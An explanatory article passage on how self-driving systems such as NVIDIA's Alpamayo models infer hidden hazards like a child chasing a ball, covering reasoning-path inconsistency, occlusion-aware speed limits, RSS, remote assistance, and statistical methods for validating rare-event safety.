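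Small general-purpose models can also miss how serious a danger is. In the Bangladesh test by Al Maruf and colleagues, InternVL3-8B rated severity best of the three models, with 61% correct, but it recognised none of the 58 most severe hazards.

Larger general models reason better about unfamiliar scenes. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact page about the Alpamayo models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on NVIDIA's out-of-distribution reasoning benchmark, while NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433.

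Predicting where a danger will be is harder than identifying it. Huang and colleagues asked models 16,437 questions about clips in their nuReasoning dataset. Without special training, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73% of the multiple-choice questions about motion correctly, but it gave an acceptable position for an object in only 2.4% of cases. It never predicted an object's path over five seconds with an average error of one metre or less. Training on the dataset raised the best small model's success rate to 52% for positions, but only to 0.2% for paths. A car can still slow down if its software predicts a child somewhere near a ball, so exact prediction matters less here than in a merge.

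None of these studies tested the strongest general models of late 2026, which may well pass a direct test of the ball.

### Keeping track of what has gone out of sight

One way to give a car common sense is to add a layer of explicit logic to its neural networks. Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2019), in *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind*, built such a layer with answer set programming. In this kind of programming, a person states rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy them. The layer uses the solver for abduction, which means reasoning back from an observation to whatever would explain it. It works on each video frame as follows:

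1. A neural network detects the visible objects. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a longer paper on the method, gives an example frame with 13 cars and two trucks, each with a box around it and a confidence score between 22 and 99.
2. The program predicts where each object it is already tracking should be by now, and calculates how well each new detection matches each prediction.
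3. The solver looks for the best overall explanation. A detection may be a known object or a new one. A known object without a detection may have left the view or gone behind something, or the detector may have missed it.
4. If the best explanation is that an object has gone behind something, the program keeps it on the list.

Suppose the car sees a girl with a ball walk behind a parked van, and then its detector doesn't detect her for five frames. If the detector misses a clearly visible child in one frame in ten, and the misses are independent, it would miss her in all five frames only once in 100,000 cases. It is much more likely that the van is blocking the view, so the car keeps the girl on its list of tracked objects. When the ball rolls out, the planner is already accounting for a child behind the van.

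If the car never saw the girl, it has no record of her to keep. The ball is just a new object coming out from behind a van, and the rules so far don't require any further explanation of it. An engineer would have to add a rule that balls do not start rolling by themselves. The solver would then have to assume that a person is behind the van, much as one of Mitchell's babies might.

That rule would work on the first ball, and anyone could read it to see why the car slowed. But it needs exceptions for wind and sloping streets, other rules have to cover scooters and dogs, and none of them helps if the detector misses the ball. Suchan and colleagues evaluated their method on KITTI and MOT, two standard benchmarks for tracking objects in video. Good tracking is evidence that the memory works, but it doesn't show that a car would infer the presence of a child it has never seen, or drive better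 as a result.

### How Alpamayo gets from video to a path

A vision-language-action model has to learn from training that a child may follow a ball, because it has no hand-written rule about balls. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models combine a vision-language model, which writes the reasoning, with a smaller network that produces the car's path.

Most of Alpamayo's driving knowledge comes from recordings. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 (the current name of Alpamayo-R1) and Alpamayo 1.5 on 80,000 hours of driving with 3 million written explanations. It trained Alpamayo 2 Super on about 115,000 hours with 3.7 million explanations. At an average of 25 mph, 115,000 hours is about 2.9 million miles. On the earlier assumptions, that would include about 290 balls and three children running after them, though NVIDIA's selection of clips may have changed those numbers. If the model connects balls with children, it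 probably learned this mainly from the general text and images used to train its vision-language part.

The explanations, which NVIDIA calls Chain of Causation, are stricter than ordinary captions. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier datasets for vague advice such as "be cautious" and for citing events that had not yet happened. Its own labelling process has five steps:

1. Select clips in which the driver makes a clear decision.
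2. Mark the moment of that decision.
3. List the things visible up to that moment that influenced it.
4. Choose the decision from a fixed list, with at most one entry for speed and one for steering.
5. Combine the causes and the decision into a short explanation.

If a driver slows for a ball and a child appears two seconds later, the annotator explaining the decision can cite the ball but not the sight of the child. This is a good rule, since the car won't have seen the child yet either. The fixed list of decisions suits the case less well. Its seven speed decisions include yielding to specific road users and adjusting speed for road features such as bends and bumps. Slowing for someone who may be behind a van doesn't quite fit either, so the annotator has to stretch the definition of one.

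After learning from these explanations, the model goes through reinforcement learning. A larger reasoning model grades the model's written reasoning, and the training also rewards paths that are good and consistent with that reasoning.

While driving, the trained model first divides each camera image into patches and turns them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels, the example size in *Alpamayo-R1*, becomes 160 tokens, each covering a square 28 pixels wide. In an image of that size, a football 20 metres away would be about two pixels wide from the wide-angle front camera and about nine from the telephoto one, so the model could easily miss the ball before any reasoning starts.

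Alpamayo 1 receives four frames from each camera, which NVIDIA describes as 0.4 seconds of history. (*Training Cars to Reason* gives two seconds.) In 0.4 seconds a ball moving at 3.5 metres per second covers 1.4 metres, enough to show that it is rolling. But a girl who walked behind the van three seconds ago does not appear in any of the frames. The symbolic layer would still have her on its list, while Alpamayo would have to infer from the ball that she is there.

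The model then writes its reasoning. Ideally, this would be that a ball has rolled out from between parked cars, that a child may follow, and that the car should slow down. Finally, the second network produces 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration *a* and a curvature, which is how sharply the path bends. A formula turns them into positions, and the speed changes at each step by

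*v*ᵢ₊₁ = *v*ᵢ + 0.1 × *a*ᵢ

To slow from 25 to 17 mph, the network could output an acceleration of −3.2 m/s² for 11 steps and zero for the other 53, with no curvature. *Alpamayo-R1* explains that learning positions directly made training sensitive to sensor noise. Using accelerations and curvatures also produces a path that a car can physically follow.

The second network works from the vision-language model's internal numbers. These include information from the images as well as the written reasoning, so the network can produce a path that does not follow from that reasoning.

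*Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning on difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path, and 25% fewer close encounters in closed-loop simulation. Reinforcement learning improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%. These are relative gains on NVIDIA's own measures, and a model's actions can still often contradict its reasoning after a 37% improvement.

### When the path contradicts the reasoning

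*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, first released in March 2026 and since updated, measures how often a model's planned path doesn't match its stated reasoning. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 rare scenarios recorded in south-western Germany, 400 of them for testing. The researchers had ten models each generate an explanation of what the car would do, then a path for the next five seconds. In one case, the explanation was that part of the lane was closed and the car would slow down and steer left, but the path went straight on at the same speed.

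To score this automatically, a small language model extracts four actions from each explanation: steering and acceleration for the first three seconds and for the last two. A program compares them with the planned path. The planning score runs from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like the expert. The last column shows what happens when a simple model of the car's motion carries out the written actions instead.

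| Model | Scenarios where the path matched all stated actions | Planning score, original path | Planning score, stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |
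| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 |

Matching all four actions is a strict standard. Alpamayo 2 matched all four in only 14% of scenarios, but 56% of its individual actions matched. The comparison between types of model is also uneven. The first four models, built for driving, received images from all around the car, while the other six received a single image from the front, which cannot show whether a ball is rolling.

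For eight of the ten models, the written plan was better than the path. An engineer could improve those models by having ordinary control software carry out the written plan. If the plan was to slow for the ball but the path held 25 mph, the software would slow the car.

The two Alpamayo models planned best but were among the least consistent, and they did worse when they followed their written plans. Some of that loss probably comes from reducing a detailed path to a few simple commands, since even the expert's actions scored only 5.93 when the researchers converted them the same way. But a second experiment also suggests that Alpamayo's path depends little on its written reasoning. When the researchers hid that reasoning from the network that produces the path, Alpamayo 2's score went from 5.06 to 5.10, well within the variation between runs. Making the reasoning nonsensical did only moderate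 harm.

This weakens one of the main reasons for having written reasoning. NVIDIA says it gives insight into why the model made a decision and helps engineers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. If Alpamayo writes that it is slowing because a child may follow the ball, the KITScenes results give an engineer little reason to believe that this caused the slowing, or even that the car will slow. She has to check the planned speed and then run the same scene without the ball. NVIDIA does not appear to have replied publicly to the study. It already uses reinforcement learning that rewards agreement, but Alpamayo 1.5 and 2 Super both went through reinforcement learning and still scored 16% and 14%.

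The study is limited because it compares each path with fixed examples, without simulating how other road users would react. It also measures only what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they reached a decision.

### Learning from explanations without writing them

Training on explanations may still help a car that never writes them on the road. Huang and colleagues tested this with nuVLA, a model they trained on their nuReasoning dataset. They kept the architecture, clips and recorded paths the same and changed only the reasoning labels. The planning score, out of 100, combines avoiding collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and similarity to the recorded driver. Without reasoning labels, nuVLA scored 64.98. Labels explaining the driver's decisions raised the score to 70.91. Adding labels on the positions of objects and the risks of alternative actions raised it to 73.09,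 although the model wrote no reasoning during the test.

This is the strongest evidence here that reasoning helps planning, because little else changed between the versions. An engineer could apply the same approach to the ball example by adding labels that explain why the driver slowed and what could have happened at 25 mph. The test does not show that the model would handle a ball it had never seen, since the training and test clips came from the same fleet.

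Alpamayo 1.5 scored 50.45 on the same benchmark, the lowest of the models tested, and was the only one not trained on nuReasoning. Its collision-avoidance score, 90.3, was close to those of three models from other groups. It lost most of its points for driving less like the recorded human driver. The low score reflects unfamiliar cameras and driving style more than weak reasoning.

Huang and colleagues also trained a version that writes its reasoning before it plans. It scored 70.23, slightly below the 70.91 of the version that was trained on the same decision labels but wrote nothing, and it took about 8.5 times as long.

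| Model | Time per answer | Distance covered at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 in a test car | 0.10 s | 1.1 m |
| nuVLA, no written reasoning | 0.20 s | 2.3 m |
| nuVLA, with written reasoning | 1.71 s | 19 m |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, action only | 2.02 s | 23 m |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, full reasoning | 2.35 s | 26 m |

The times were measured on different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable. The last two rows are from Liu and colleagues. In at least half of their scenarios, the slowest three would not have finished when the danger came into view. Qwen3-VL-8B would be too slow even with shorter output, because it takes two seconds just to name an action.

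To avoid the delay, NVIDIA keeps the large models out of the car. It describes the published Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres, which developers use to train smaller models for the vehicle. It expects the first production cars with these smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027. A small model could learn from its teacher to slow for balls, but only if someone gives the teacher scenes with balls in them. It may not learn the general knowledge that would help with other unfamiliar objects.

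Another option is to write out reasoning only when a scene seems to need it. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions AdaThinkDrive, a system that does this. In the ball example, though, the system would first have to recognise that a scene as ordinary as a toy in the street needs reasoning.

### A small model that beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5

On November 2, 2026, the research group KE:SAI released a driving model with 68 million parameters. Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 each have 10 billion, about 150 times as many. KE:SAI's model uses only a front camera and writes no reasoning. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), it outscored both Alpamayo models in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, after less than a day of training on eight processors.

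KE:SAI attributes much of this to preventing shortcuts. One common shortcut is to hold the current speed, which is nearly always right in recorded driving but wrong when a ball appears. The group therefore trained the network in three stages:

1. The network learns to perceive the scene, without knowing the car's speed.
2. It receives the speed and learns to drive, without any points marking the route ahead.
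3. It receives up to three route points, but the training program drops each one 91% of the time. In about 75% of examples (0.91³), none is left and the network has to rely on the camera.

The result shows that a model can drive well in AlpaSim without language, and that a careful training method can make up for a model being much smaller. It does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in training data, method and architecture. KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes, so its model had been trained on the simulator's reconstructed images. NVIDIA's larger Alpamayo 2 Super also does better than the two models KE:SAI's model beat. It scores 1.50 in AlpaSim, compared with 1.37 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.73 for Alpamayo 1, though the margins of error for Alpamayo 2 Super and Alpamayo 1.5 overlap.

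The comparison shows even less about events missing from the training data. KE:SAI trained on about 1,800 hours of driving, or 45,000 miles at 25 mph. On the earlier assumptions, that would contain four or five balls and probably no child behind any of them, so a model without general knowledge would have almost nothing from which to learn that a child may follow a ball. The simulator would rarely expose this gap. NVIDIA's own AlpaSim test used 913 scenes of about 20 seconds each, or roughly 130 miles in total. Unless someone chose scenes with balls in them, only about one such test in 80 would contain one.

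### Invented hazards

A model that can infer hidden hazards can also report hazards that don't exist. Liu and colleagues scored how well the evidence in the scene supported each model's warnings, with 1 as the best score. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.04 before training and 0.26 afterwards, the highest of the seven models they trained. Of its low-scoring answers that they inspected, 81% gave a road user the wrong position or action, while purely invented hazards were less common. In the ball example, the model might see a child standing safely on the far pavement and report that she is about to run out from behind the van.

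The harm from false alarms depends on how the car responds. As with plastic bags, many false alarms are acceptable if the car only slows gently for them.

Alpamayo 2 Super can draw a box around each object it mentions, and NVIDIA also suggests that automatic checks could flag missing or inconsistent boxes. This would catch a ball the model had made up. But a child hidden behind a van has no box either, so a check that required one for everything in the reasoning would reject the inference the car needs to make. The engineer should require a box for the ball but let the model treat the child as a possibility without one.

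## Safeguards for events the training missed

Retraining and reasoning work only if the car treats a ball as a warning. If its software ignores the ball, the child's safety depends on precautions that don't depend on noticing it. The car can drive slowly wherever someone might be hidden, avoid certain streets at certain hours, or get help from sensors and people outside it.

### A speed limit for blocked views

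Suppose a child could step out from behind a van 5 metres ahead. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, rearrange the stopping-distance formula to give the highest speed from which a car can still stop in time:

*v* = √(*t*²*a*² + 2*ad*) − *ta*

Here *t* is the reaction time, *a* the braking rate and *d* the distance to the child. With the earlier values of 0.5 seconds and 7 m/s², *v* comes to 5.6 m/s, or about 12.5 mph. At 12 mph the car stops about 25 centimetres short of her. To follow this rule, the car only has to detect that the van is blocking its view.

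As the car approaches the van, the distance shrinks and the limit falls, to about 6 mph at 2 metres. The limit stops applying once the child could no longer get in front of the car before it passes. If she needs *T* seconds to get from where she first becomes visible into the car's path, the worst moment for her to appear is when the car is exactly *T* seconds away. The car then has *vT* metres in which to stop, which is enough only if

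*v* ≤ 2*a*(*T* − *t*)

A steady 12.5 mph is slow enough if the child takes at least 0.9 seconds to reach the car's path. That time depends on her speed and on how far the car keeps from the parked vehicles.

| Distance from the child's hiding place to the car's path | Highest safe speed, child walking at 1.6 m/s | Highest safe speed, child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4 mph | none |
| 2 m | 23 mph | 5 mph |
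| 3 m | 43 mph | 16 mph |

If a child runs out from 1 metre to the side of the car's path, the child is in front of the car before it can react, so slowing down can only make the impact less severe. Each extra metre of sideways distance makes a large difference, and Graubohm and colleagues cite earlier work that found this distance to be the most important precaution. On a narrow street with oncoming traffic, the car may have no room to move over.

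### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to express careful driving in mathematics. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines safe distances between road users and how a car must respond when a distance becomes unsafe, usually by braking. These rules form a separate layer that can overrule the driving software's decisions, however it reached them.

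When its view is blocked, the car must assume that any hidden spot may contain a road user moving at any speed, except in situations that count as unreasonable under the model. One such situation is a pedestrian jumping out from behind a parked car, so the car may assume that a pedestrian hidden there will stay where she is.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* explains the reason with almost the same example. A child chasing a ball runs out from a line of parked cars at 10 km/h, and the car's front camera can first detect her when she is 0.3 metres ahead. To always be able to stop before reaching her path, the car would have to drive slower than 1 m/s (about 2 mph), even 5 metres to the side of the parked cars. Mobileye rejects this as "too defensive". The rule is stricter than the table above because the car may never count on passing before the child arrives.

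Mobileye instead sets conditions for deciding afterwards who was responsible. A car travelling at a reasonable speed is not held responsible if it did not accelerate after the child came into view, braked until it stopped or hit her, and averaged a lower speed than she did between her appearance and the stop or collision. Graubohm and colleagues point out that meeting the last condition could require driving below 10 km/h where the view is blocked, which is hard to reconcile with calling such caution excessive.

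By that condition, Waymo's car would probably have been responsible in Santa Monica. On the assumptions used earlier, it covered 7.4 metres in the 1.2 seconds between detecting the girl and hitting her, an average of about 14 mph, and she was almost certainly slower. Under the 2017 exception, the car could have assumed that she would not come out. But Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) says that drivers near a school should expect pedestrians to step into the road. The result therefore depends on which assumption an engineer enters for that street. RSS can guarantee that the car acts on that assumption, but the car could still hit a child who behaves differently.

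### What slow driving does to traffic

On some streets, parked cars block the view every few metres. Driving a 200-metre block at 12 mph instead of 25 takes 37 seconds instead of 18, so five such blocks add just over a minute and a half to a trip. Drivers stuck behind the car may follow too closely or overtake.

Graubohm and colleagues simulated a harder case, in which oncoming traffic forces a car to pass three parked motorhomes with only 0.325 metres to spare. They assumed a reaction time of one second, slightly weaker braking and a pedestrian who walks. The car slowed almost to a standstill at each motorhome, and the trip took 29.1 seconds instead of 16.8. With extremely pessimistic assumptions, including icy roads and sprinting pedestrians, the trip took 76 seconds.

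*OnCue* (2026) reports a similar result across many simulated streets, using a planner that accounts for imagined hazards near parked vehicles and in crossing lanes. To travel as short a distance in four seconds, an ordinary planner needed its desired speed cut to 30% of normal, which would be 7.5 mph on a 25 mph street.

Engineers can make the slowing smoother or more selective. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) treats the hidden part of the road as probably clear but keeps the option of braking in time if it isn't. In a simulation with a stationary vehicle behind the crest of a hill, it slowed early enough that its emergency filter never had to activate. The system in *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses visible cues, such as parked cars and other pedestrians, to estimate how likely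 someone is to emerge, and adjusts the car's driving accordingly. An engineer could add balls to the cues, but any extra slowing for a ball would then again depend on the car recognising it. The car therefore needs a basic speed limit for blocked views that applies even without a cue.

A speed rule can also be used to train a network. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a hand-written driving program that slows before a blocked view in simulated scenes, in the same way whether or not a pedestrian then steps out. The network therefore learns to slow for the blocked view itself, instead of copying a simulated driver that knows where the child is hiding.

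None of this determines how much delay is acceptable. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not be the only ones to decide which collisions a car may be unable to avoid. They also suggest changing streets so that nobody can step out of a hidden spot right beside the lane. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) want companies to be open about where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. For the ball and the child, a company could publish the child's running speed and sideways distance that its cars allow for.

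### Limits on where and when the car drives

A company can also narrow the car's operational design domain so that the car isn't on the street when the ball appears. This works no matter how little time the car would have had to react. Blad reports that Atlanta's school district, like Austin's, asked Waymo not to offer rides at pick-up and drop-off times.

A similar ban in Santa Monica would have prevented the January collision. It would do less to protect children who chase balls into the road. The hours Austin asked for total just over eight per school day, or about 17% of the year if there are 180 school days, and children also play outside at weekends and in the summer holidays. Some passengers who couldn't get a robotaxi would also travel past the school with a human driver, who might go faster.

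A lower speed limit at those hours would cause less disruption. If Waymo's map had extended the 15 mph zone in Santa Monica by one block at drop-off time, the car would probably have stopped before reaching the girl. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2019) proposes maps that mark where to expect hidden pedestrians, and uses data from many cars to identify school zones automatically. Such a map would still miss one-off events, such as a birthday party in a front garden.

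### Detecting unfamiliar input

Koopman once saw a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it. Something looked odd, and before he understood what it was, he reduced the risk by slowing down instead of driving between them. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see.

Engineers try to give cars a similar ability with software that measures how much a scene differs from the training data. One method compares the network's internal numbers for the scene with those for the training clips. Another runs several separately trained networks and checks whether they disagree. If the result passes a threshold, the car slows down or asks for help. Koopman considers the problem far from solved, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for.

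A check that flags unusual images can finish in a fraction of a second, soon enough for the car to slow down for a ball, but it would probably not flag a ball on a residential street because a ball looks ordinary there. Lowering the threshold causes false alarms. If the software checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one in 10,000, the car gets a false alarm about every 17 minutes, so it would have to respond gently. This safeguard is better suited to a flooded road or a fallen tree than to familiar objects that may mean someone is out of sight nearby.

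### Sensors beside the road

A camera or lidar on a lamp post could detect the child behind the van and send her position to the car. It would be the only safeguard here that tells the car where the child actually is, and it might do so before the ball reaches the road. Suppose the sensor detects her two seconds before she steps out, the message takes half a second to arrive, and the car takes half a second to react. The car then has one second to brake before she steps out, enough to slow from 25 mph to about 18 with gentle braking or about 9 with hard braking.

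Liu and Feng include roadside sensors among the ways to make dangerous events rarer, but warn that many existing systems may make perception and decisions worse in such situations, because the extra information adds complexity and delay. At 25 mph, a car travels 1.1 metres in each tenth of a second of delay. Cities are also unlikely to equip every residential street. A car must not treat the lack of a warning as proof that nobody is there, so it still needs the speed rule wherever the sensors might have failed.

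### Remote assistance

A driverless car can request guidance from a remote worker when its software is uncertain how to proceed. Waymo has about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Half are in the United States and half in the Philippines. They give advice and do not drive the cars. Only a special US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

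Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how often their staff help their robotaxis, and all seven refused to tell him, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*. Waymo did say that a typical exchange between a car and its staff lasts a few seconds, and that the car usually solves the problem before anyone answers.

Koopman thinks robotaxis are not yet viable for general use without this help, and sets four conditions for it to be safe. The January 12, 2026, event in Austin, which happened after the software update in Waymo's school-bus recall, met two of them.

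1. The car has to know when to ask. It did. The NTSB reports that it was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and that it asked whether this was a school bus with active signals.
2. The person has to understand the scene. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, but an agent in Michigan answered "No". Four other vehicles had driven past the bus before the answer came, which may have made the scene look like normal traffic. The NTSB's account does not explain what the agent could see.
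3. There must be enough time and the means to act. The car was empty and standing still, so it could have waited until the bus left. The agent only had to give the right answer.
4. Human mistakes must be rare, because the car often can't correct them. This one sent the car past a bus that was picking up children.

Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office thinks the Austin event casts doubt on this. The car had stopped for the bus by itself, then started moving after a person gave it a wrong one-word answer. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, because the agency had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March. A design that lets a single wrong answer override the car's decision to stop may be as much to blame as the person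 who gave the answer.

Even a low error rate among the staff who answer cars' questions may be too high. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If 500 of those encounters a week led to a question and staff got one answer in 1,000 wrong, a car would receive a wrong answer every two weeks on average. Mistaking another vehicle for a school bus causes a short wait, but failing to recognize a real one can endanger a child. An engineer could therefore require a second person to confirm any answer that lets the car pass a possible school bus. This would catch careless mistakes, but not those that both people make because the camera view is poor.

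School buses can also send warnings to approaching drivers through HAAS Alert's Safety Cloud, a product described in School Bus Fleet. A robotaxi that could receive these warnings would have less need to ask a person about a bus, but this approach wouldn't work for objects without transmitters, such as a ball in the road.

### Why remote help can't save a running child

SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* reports that Markey said at a Senate hearing in February 2026 that Waymo's remote staff might need to intervene "in a split second", which they cannot do. Waymo gives the delay on its connection to the Philippines as 250 milliseconds. Suppose someone is already watching the right car, has a brake button and presses it one second after the child appears. With the delay, the car begins to brake after 1.25 seconds. At 25 mph it travels 14 metres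 before then, so it hits a child 10 metres ahead at full speed. The car's own software, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, would have slowed the car to 18 mph by the time it hit the child.

In practice nobody is watching each car, and Waymo's staff have no such button. Tesla's staff can take control as a last resort, but only at speeds up to 10 mph, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. Koopman estimates that a person may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene. In ten seconds, a car at 25 mph travels 112 metres.

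Asking for help as soon as the ball appears would also be too slow. In the scenarios that Liu and colleagues collected, the collision or near-collision came about 2.9 seconds after the first clue, so an exchange of a few seconds would often end too late. The car has to slow down before it asks. Once it has stopped, a person could help it decide whether to drive on while the ball is still under the van, though that person can't see behind the van either.

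In Santa Monica, remote staff became involved only after the car had hit the girl. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the staff called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

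## Testing whether the gap is closed

After retraining the network and adding safeguards, the engineer has to decide whether the car is ready for the street. Passing one test with a ball proves very little, because a car that hits one child in ten has a 90% chance of passing. She can draw on four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plans scored against recordings | How close the planned path is to a human driver's, on real camera images | What happens once the car departs from the recorded path |
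| Closed-loop simulation | How often the car hits the child in thousands of varied runs | Whether real children, balls and cameras match the simulated ones |
| Track runs with a dummy | Whether the real car brakes as the simulator predicts | Rare failures, because each run takes time and money |
| Crash records from the street | How often the whole fleet hurts people, compared with human drivers | How the cars handle one particular rare event |

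### The rule of three

If the car drives through 3,000 independent simulated scenes in which a child follows a ball, and never hits the child, its true failure rate in such scenes could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

If the car fails in a fraction *p* of such scenes and the runs are independent, it passes all *N* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The engineer looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would be a 1-in-20 stroke of luck:

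(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*N*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such scenes. On the earlier assumptions, 3,000 robotaxis would meet 219 children chasing balls each year, so at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 they would hit a child about once every four and a half years.

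If the car fails once in the 3,000 runs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*N*, or 1 in 630. If the engineer fixes that failure, she needs new scenes for the next test, because she has adjusted the car to the old ones and a clean result on them would prove little. Repeated attempts weaken the evidence even with new scenes. If she tests 14 versions of the software that each fail once in 1,000 runs on average, there is about an even chance that at least one passes by luck.

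### Why 3,000 variations may count as 100

The rule holds only for independent trials, and variations of one scenario are rarely independent. Suppose the engineer builds 100 streets and runs 30 variations on each, changing the child's speed and the delay after the ball. If the car fails to detect balls against the pale paving of one street, it will probably fail in all 30 variations there. If it handles one variation on a street, the other 29 add little evidence.

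Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. With *m* runs per street and a correlation *ρ* between the results on the same street, *N* runs are worth

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If *ρ* is 0, the 3,000 runs count in full and the limit is 0.1%. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are worth 194 runs and the limit is about 1.5%. If every street gives the same result 30 times, they are worth 100 runs and the limit is 3%. Adding streets therefore improves the evidence much more than adding variations.

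The correction can't account for a fault that all the streets share. If every simulated child runs upright, no run includes a child who crouches to grab the ball, and a million more runs would not help. The limit also applies only to the mix of scenes from which the engineer drew her runs. If she runs every combination in a table once, she gives a half-second delay the same weight as a three-second one, regardless of how often each occurs on real streets.

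### How many miles would prove a car safe?

The same rule gives a minimum distance for testing on real roads. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. The distance is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover it. The 3,000 robotaxis assumed earlier would need about 15 months.

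The figure is based on deaths, but one crash can kill several people. The blog Driverless Future estimates that this overstates how often human drivers have fatal crashes by about 9%. Counting fatal crashes instead would raise the requirement to roughly 300 million miles.

A large fleet will eventually be involved in a death, and the company then needs far more miles to assess its cars' safety. To measure a death rate to within 20%, it has to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a company would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers.

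*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of this kind for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters little for the 11 billion miles, over which about 100 people would die, but a great deal for a car that is much safer than human drivers. If the car's true death rate were 80% below the human one, the same formula would give only 177 million miles. Human drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance, and about one time in seven they would cause none, so even a record with no deaths would not be convincing.

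A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. This is a fair objection to making 275 million miles a requirement for deployment, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about an event the precautions overlooked.

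Testing the case of the ball and the child through real driving would take even longer. If such an event happens once per million miles, 3,000 real trials would take 3 billion miles, or nearly 14 years for the 3,000 robotaxis, and the software would change many times before the test ended.

### Making danger common, then correcting for it

In simulation, the engineer can make dangerous moments more frequent and then correct the result for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

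Suppose a child follows one ball in 100, and the car hits the child in 2% of those cases. The true rate is one collision per 5,000 balls. A tester who simulates 10,000 balls, with children appearing at their natural rate, should expect about 100 children and two collisions. By chance, the tester could easily see no collisions or four, so the estimate is almost useless.

She now makes a child follow half of the balls. The same 10,000 runs contain about 5,000 children and 100 collisions. Since a child follows 50 times as often as in reality, each collision counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, of a collision:

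100 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.0002

The estimate is again one in 5,000, but its typical error is now about 10%. Without the method, the number of runs needed is about 1/(*p* × *ε*²), where *ε* is the relative error (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*). For an error of 10% that is 500,000 runs, 50 times as many as the engineer used.

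The method can go badly wrong if the engineer makes the wrong moments common. Suppose 5% of the children who follow a ball come out after three seconds or more. She expects trouble at around two seconds, so her test produces these late children 100 times less often than it should. The test then contains only two or three of them, and a collision with one counts as 2 instead of 0.02. The other 100 collisions add up to 2, so a single collision with a late child doubles the estimate. If the car happens to avoid hitting those few children, she doesn't learn of the problem.

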